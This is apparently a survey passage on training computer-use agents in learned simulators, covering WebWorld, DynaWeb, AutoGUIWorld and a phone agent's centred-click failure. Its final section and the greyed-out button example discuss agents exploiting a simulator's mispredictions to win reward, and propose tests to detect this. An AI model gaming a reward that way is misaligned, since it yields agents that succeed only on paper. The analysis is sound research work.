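A model can learn from simulated practice by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, an agent works through tasks on predicted pages, a filter discards the attempts that seem to have failed, and a model learns to reproduce the actions in the rest. In reinforcement learning, the agent being trained acts on the predicted pages itself, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour before trying again. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the same two approaches for environments in general. Researchers have traditionally used a teacher model to produce good attempts for imitation, while more recent work concentrates on reinforcement learning.

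### Who decides that a task succeeded?

On a self-hosted shop, a program can check whether the mug is in the cart. In a predicted shop, the cart exists only as text, so a language model usually has to read the predicted pages and decide whether the task is complete. DynaWeb, for example, gives a simulated attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, based on what Ding and colleagues call model-based self-assessment.

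Such a judge can assess every predicted page correctly and still reward a useless action. Suppose a shop requires customers to choose a colour before "Add to cart" works. An agent chooses the colour first in half of its attempts (all numbers here are invented), and these succeed 80 percent of the time both in reality and in the simulation. In the other half, it clicks the greyed-out button, which never works in reality but appears to work 90 percent of the time in the simulation. The useless click then appears in 53 percent of the attempts that pass the filter.

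Imitating these attempts once raises the share of useless clicks only from 50 to 53 percent. But each repetition multiplies the odds of the useless click by 9/8, so after 19 rounds it would appear in about nine attempts out of ten. A small bias in the simulator can therefore matter more in reinforcement learning, which makes many such updates, than in a single round of imitation.

### Naming the task after the attempt

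Xiao and colleagues use WebWorld to produce attempts for imitation. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model makes a concrete task vague. "Book a flight to London on March 15th" becomes a flight to somewhere, at some time.
2. An agent pursues the vague goal on pages predicted by WebWorld.
3. A language model reads the first page, the actions and the last page, and writes the specific request that this attempt would have fulfilled. It rejects attempts that wander without a clear outcome, repeat themselves or end on the page where they began.
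4. The agent carries out the specific task.
5. A filter keeps only the successful attempts.

The vague goal presumably helps because nobody knows in advance what a predicted site will contain. If the task is to buy a blue mug and WebWorld generates a shop that sells only red ones, the attempt is wasted. An agent told to put some product in the cart can choose a red mug, and the task then becomes buying that mug.

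This procedure produced 8,000 trajectories, which Xiao and colleagues used to fine-tune two Qwen3 models:

| Agent | MiniWoB++ (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 63.2 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 26.6 |

The 14B model's gain on WebArena is between four and five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The 8B model's gain of 10.9 points is probably overstated, because its starting score of 9.8 percent doesn't match its scores on the separate groups of tasks. It scored 17.1 percent on e-commerce, 9.4 on the code-hosting site, 5.0 on the forum and 18.2 on the remaining tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, these scores average about 14 percent, and the same weights come close to the published averages in every other row. The standard error given for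 the 9.8 percent is also too large for WebArena's 812 tasks and would fit about 270. The baseline may therefore come from an incomplete run, in which case the real gain is closer to 7 points.

The improvement varied by site. On the forum, the 8B model rose from 5.0 to 23.3 percent and the 14B model from 6.3 to 21.0 percent. On tasks outside e-commerce, code hosting and the forum, both models fell by 0.7 percentage points.

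### Is it the world model or the teacher?

Xiao and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning. This shows that the simulated trajectories are useful training data, but it doesn't show that the world model made them useful. They don't identify the agent that produced the 8,000 trajectories. If it was a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B may have improved mainly by copying it, and might have improved as much by copying it on real websites.

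The obvious baseline would use the same agent, starting tasks and filter, but with 8,000 successful attempts from real sites. Xiao and colleagues already had data for something close to this, because WebWorld's training data includes successful attempts at synthetic tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of those attempts would show whether simulated pages add anything beyond the recordings used to train the simulator. If the two sets of trajectories worked equally well, a simulator could still be useful because it can keep producing new attempts without visiting any site.

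Another useful comparison would replace WebWorld with a language model that has been prompted, but not trained, to predict pages. This would test whether WebWorld's million training items improve the practice an agent gets.

### Prompted and trained simulators

Other systems from 2025 differ on exactly this point. UI-Simulator and Simia prompt a commercial language model to play the environment, while DreamGym and WebSynthesis train their own. Xiao and colleagues compare them as follows:

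| System | Simulator | Real data used to train it | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Simulator | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | None | Produces trajectories aimed at the agent's weaknesses |
| Simia | o4-mini, prompted | None | Produces trajectories from descriptions of tools, for imitation and reinforcement learning |
| DreamGym | Trained model, 8B | About 14,000 items from benchmarks | Replays stored experience and retrieves similar cases |
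| WebSynthesis | Trained model, 7B | About 4,000 items from benchmarks | Searches a tree of predicted pages for good trajectories |

UI-Simulator also retrieves reference material while it predicts, so it doesn't rely only on what GPT-4o-mini learned in training. DreamGym gives its simulator the full history of an attempt, while WebSynthesis gives its own only the latest page. When WebSynthesis simulates a shop, its predicted pages could therefore omit a voucher that the agent entered two pages earlier.

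This comparison leaves out the rewards and how much the agents improved, so it doesn't show which design trains agents better. The best evidence on whether training the simulator matters comes from DynaWeb, which Ding and colleagues tested with both a trained and an untrained simulator.

### Reinforcement learning on five predicted pages

DynaWeb starts from an agent that already works reasonably well. NNetNav is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned on recorded web sessions. Ding and colleagues then train it further:

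1. They draw a task and a starting page from the recordings. The page can come from the middle of a session.
2. The agent acts on predicted pages for up to five steps.
3. A model judges whether the attempt completed the task, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The system replaces half of the simulated attempts, chosen at random, with expert recordings from the real environment.
5. The agent learns from the mixed group, and the cycle repeats.

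Starting a rollout partway through a task lets the agent practise the final steps. Buying a mug may take ten steps from the home page, so a five-step rollout from there would not reach the order confirmation, but one that starts in the cart can.

The learning algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), resembles GRPO but treats each attempt as a whole. Let yᵢ be all the reasoning and actions the agent wrote during attempt i, and |yᵢ| its length in tokens. GSPO measures how much the policy has changed by

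sᵢ = (π_new(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ))^(1/|yᵢ|),

and maximises the average over the group of

min(sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. The exponent makes attempts of different lengths comparable. If each of 500 tokens becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the whole attempt becomes 65 percent more likely, but sᵢ is only 1.001. The clipping removes the incentive to push sᵢ further once it has moved beyond ε in the rewarded direction.

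The expert recordings also let the agent learn when every simulated attempt fails. Four failed attempts on their own have equal rewards, so the agent learns nothing from them. If four successful expert recordings join the group, each recording gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The agent then becomes more likely to act as the expert did. This is close to imitation, so DynaWeb combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

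### What DynaWeb's simulator adds

Ding and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. These are the average success rates, with every site counting equally:

| Agent | WebArena (%) | WebVoyager (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| NNetNav, the starting point | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Lookahead with a world model | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| WebRL, reinforcement learning on stored real attempts | 26.7 | 30.8 |
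| DynaWeb with an untrained simulator | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| DynaWeb | 31.0 | 35.4 |

(The WebVoyager figures for the first three rows are averages calculated from the published results for 13 sites.)

DynaWeb roughly doubled its starting score on WebArena. Its lead over WebRL there is less certain because it is a little under two standard errors, assuming the evaluation used all 812 tasks.

The fourth row comes closest to the comparison that WebWorld lacks. The agent, algorithm and training procedure were the same, but the pages were predicted by GPT-oss-120b, which hadn't been trained for that task. The agent didn't improve on live sites, and it gained 5 points on WebArena, compared with 15 with the trained simulator. So most of DynaWeb's improvement depends on having trained the world model, and the expert recordings alone don't produce it. The one gap in this argument is that an untrained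 simulator might make the agent worse, cancelling out some of the benefit of the recordings. Running the same algorithm on expert recordings alone would settle that.

When Ding and colleagues trained the agent only on simulated practice, without real recordings, it tended to end up worse than before the training. They attribute this to invented content and accumulated errors. With about 40 percent real recordings, the agent clearly improved, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

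Agents did best when rollouts averaged four to five predicted steps. Shorter rollouts seldom completed a task, and longer ones contained more mistakes. In DynaWeb, about 4 percent of predicted pages were completely wrong. If errors are independent, about one in five rollouts would contain such a page after five steps, and about one in three after ten.

DynaWeb did not help on every site. The agent's score on GitHub fell from 14.1 to 11.2 percent, and its score on arXiv rose but stayed below WebRL's. Ding and colleagues suggest that these sites need longer plans and change faster.

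### Learning from generated screenshots

*AutoGUIWorld* turns sessions drawn by GPT-Image-2 into training data for desktop agents. A planning model writes the full list of actions before the image generator draws any of the results, so the agent being trained never acts in the session. A separate tool locates the button to be clicked, and the button's position serves as a label. After quality checks, 79,266 training steps remained. The agent learns to reproduce the planner's actions, without any reward.

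Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, improved on all five benchmarks after training on these steps:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 361 tasks on Ubuntu | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 154 tasks on Windows | 19.4 | 27.9 |
| macOSWorld | 231 tasks on macOS | 28.1 | 45.0 |
| ScienceBoard | 143 tasks in scientific software | 14.0 | 32.2 |
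| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating 1,581 elements on screenshots | 31.7 | 57.1 |

The gains on macOSWorld and ScienceBoard are each over three standard errors, and those on OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena are each around two. Half of the 26 extra tasks solved on ScienceBoard involve one program, the graphing calculator KAlgebra.

Agents can evidently learn something from generated screenshots that helps them on real computers, but it is less clear what they learn. The largest gain is on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the agent only has to point at the right element and nothing happens afterwards. Some of the improvement on full tasks may therefore come from more accurate clicking, which an agent can learn from realistic screens even if the predicted results of its actions are wrong. The fine-tuned model also learned the exact response format that the tests use, while the original model had to follow it from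 instructions.

Researchers could separate these effects by training a copy of the model on the same screenshots and actions, but without the earlier steps of each session. If the copy did as well as the original on full tasks, the predicted transitions would have contributed little.

The training made the agent worse at web browsing. Its success on Chrome tasks fell from 39.0 to 26.0 percent on OSWorld and from 11.2 to 0 percent on Windows Agent Arena. A shortage of examples can't be the reason, because Chrome accounts for 44 percent of the training steps, more than any other environment. Success on macOSWorld's safety tasks also fell, from 20.7 to 17.2 percent, but that is a difference of only one task out of 29.

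Fewer than 1 percent of the generated desktop sessions end in failure, and none of the sessions contains a labelled obstacle that the agent has to clear first. An agent trained on them also gets little practice at recovering when an action doesn't work.

*AutoGUIWorld* also reports that the same model scored lower on all four sets of full tasks when trained on real data, about 350,000 steps from human demonstrations in AgentNet, with 16.8 percent on ScienceBoard at best. This doesn't show that generated screens are better than real ones, because the two agents differed in other ways. The one trained on AgentNet reasoned at length before acting, which the other did not, and it learned from people instead of a planning model. As with WebWorld, a fair test would have the same teacher work in both environments.

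### A button at 149, a click at 499

Xu and colleagues found a more specific problem when they trained a phone agent on screens that a world model had written as code. They took the first screens and instructions from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone sessions. The agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, attempted the tasks on generated screens and then trained on the attempts that GPT-5.4 chose to keep. Although GPT-5.4 selected the attempts, the actions were the agent's own, so any gain couldn't come from copying a stronger agent's actions.

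On real recordings from AndroidControl, the share of correct steps fell from 40.2 to 28.7 percent, mainly because click accuracy dropped from 39.4 to 20.7 percent. The trained agent aimed most of its clicks near a horizontal position of 499, which is roughly the middle of the screen on the agent's coordinate scale.

The generated screens explain this, because clicking near the middle tended to work on them. On a real stopwatch screen, the "Lap" button is near the left edge, at 149. The world model left that button out and centred the remaining controls, and the trained agent clicked near 499. On a real account page, the switch is at the far right, at 919. The generated version dropped most of the settings and kept the profile in the middle, and the agent clicked at 501.

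A judge that checks whether each screen follows from the action might miss this error, because a stopwatch with wrongly centred buttons still starts and stops. The error matters only to an agent that learns positions from the screen. It is avoidable, since the agent in *AutoGUIWorld* became much better at locating elements after training on generated images. That system edits the previous screenshot instead of writing each screen from scratch, which may preserve the layout better, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the result.

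Surprisingly, the same phone agent did better on AndroidWorld, where its success rate rose from 40.1 to 45.0 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to plan better. But the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With longer training, the rate fell to 41.6 percent.

The two results may also measure different skills. The starting score of 40.1 percent matches the one Xu and colleagues report for M3A, a framework in which the agent selects an element by its number in a list. If they also used M3A here, the agent didn't have to give coordinates, so its tendency to click in the middle couldn't have lowered its score. An agent that has to give coordinates would presumably have done worse.

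### Do agents learn to exploit the simulator?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning might discover actions that succeed only because the world model mispredicts their results, like the click on the greyed-out button. This is a reasonable concern because WebWorld tends to predict success. Xiao and colleagues warn that this tendency could hinder learning, but they didn't measure whether it does.

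The existing results at most suggest that agents learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Almost all of the ALFWorld agent's simulated successes failed on replay, but it hadn't been trained in the simulation, so it hadn't learned to exploit anything. DynaWeb's agent got worse when it trained on simulated pages alone. Exploitation could explain this, but so could predicted pages that were too unreliable to learn from. The phone agent clearly learned a simulator's mistake, clicking in the middle of the screen. But it learned this by imitating attempts on distorted screens, and there is no sign that it searched for a weakness.

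A direct test would measure one agent's success rate throughout training, both in the simulation and on a self-hosted copy of the real site. If the simulated rate kept rising while the real rate fell, the agent would be learning to exploit the simulator's errors. Replaying its successful simulated attempts on the real site would show which false predictions it relied on. DynaWeb's short rollouts and real recordings should both limit the problem, because they give the agent fewer chances to be rewarded for relying on a false prediction.

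### Prediction as an extra exercise

An agent can also learn from next-page prediction without practising in a simulator. Each recorded step contains an action and its result, but ordinary imitation trains the agent only on the action. DynaWeb's agent and the one in *AutoGUIWorld* both train only on their own output, while the pages serve as input. An auxiliary task adds the missing target:

L = −log π(aₜ | I, hₜ) − λ log π(oₜ₊₁ | I, hₜ, aₜ).

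Here λ sets the weight of the prediction loss. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* adds such a loss during reinforcement learning in the environment. The agent's predictions never become its input, so their errors can't build up over a rollout, and there is no simulated reward to exploit.

The extra task can also use attempts excluded from imitation. The agent shouldn't learn to click the greyed-out button, but a recorded click still shows correctly what the button does.

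Better performance after such training doesn't prove that the agent has learned how the environment works, since additional training of any kind might help. The coin-flip control from *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* is designed to detect this, and experiments with simulated practice could use a similar one. For example, an agent could train on rollouts that show the predicted pages for a different action than the one it took. If it improved as much as an agent that received the right pages, it would not be learning from the predictions.
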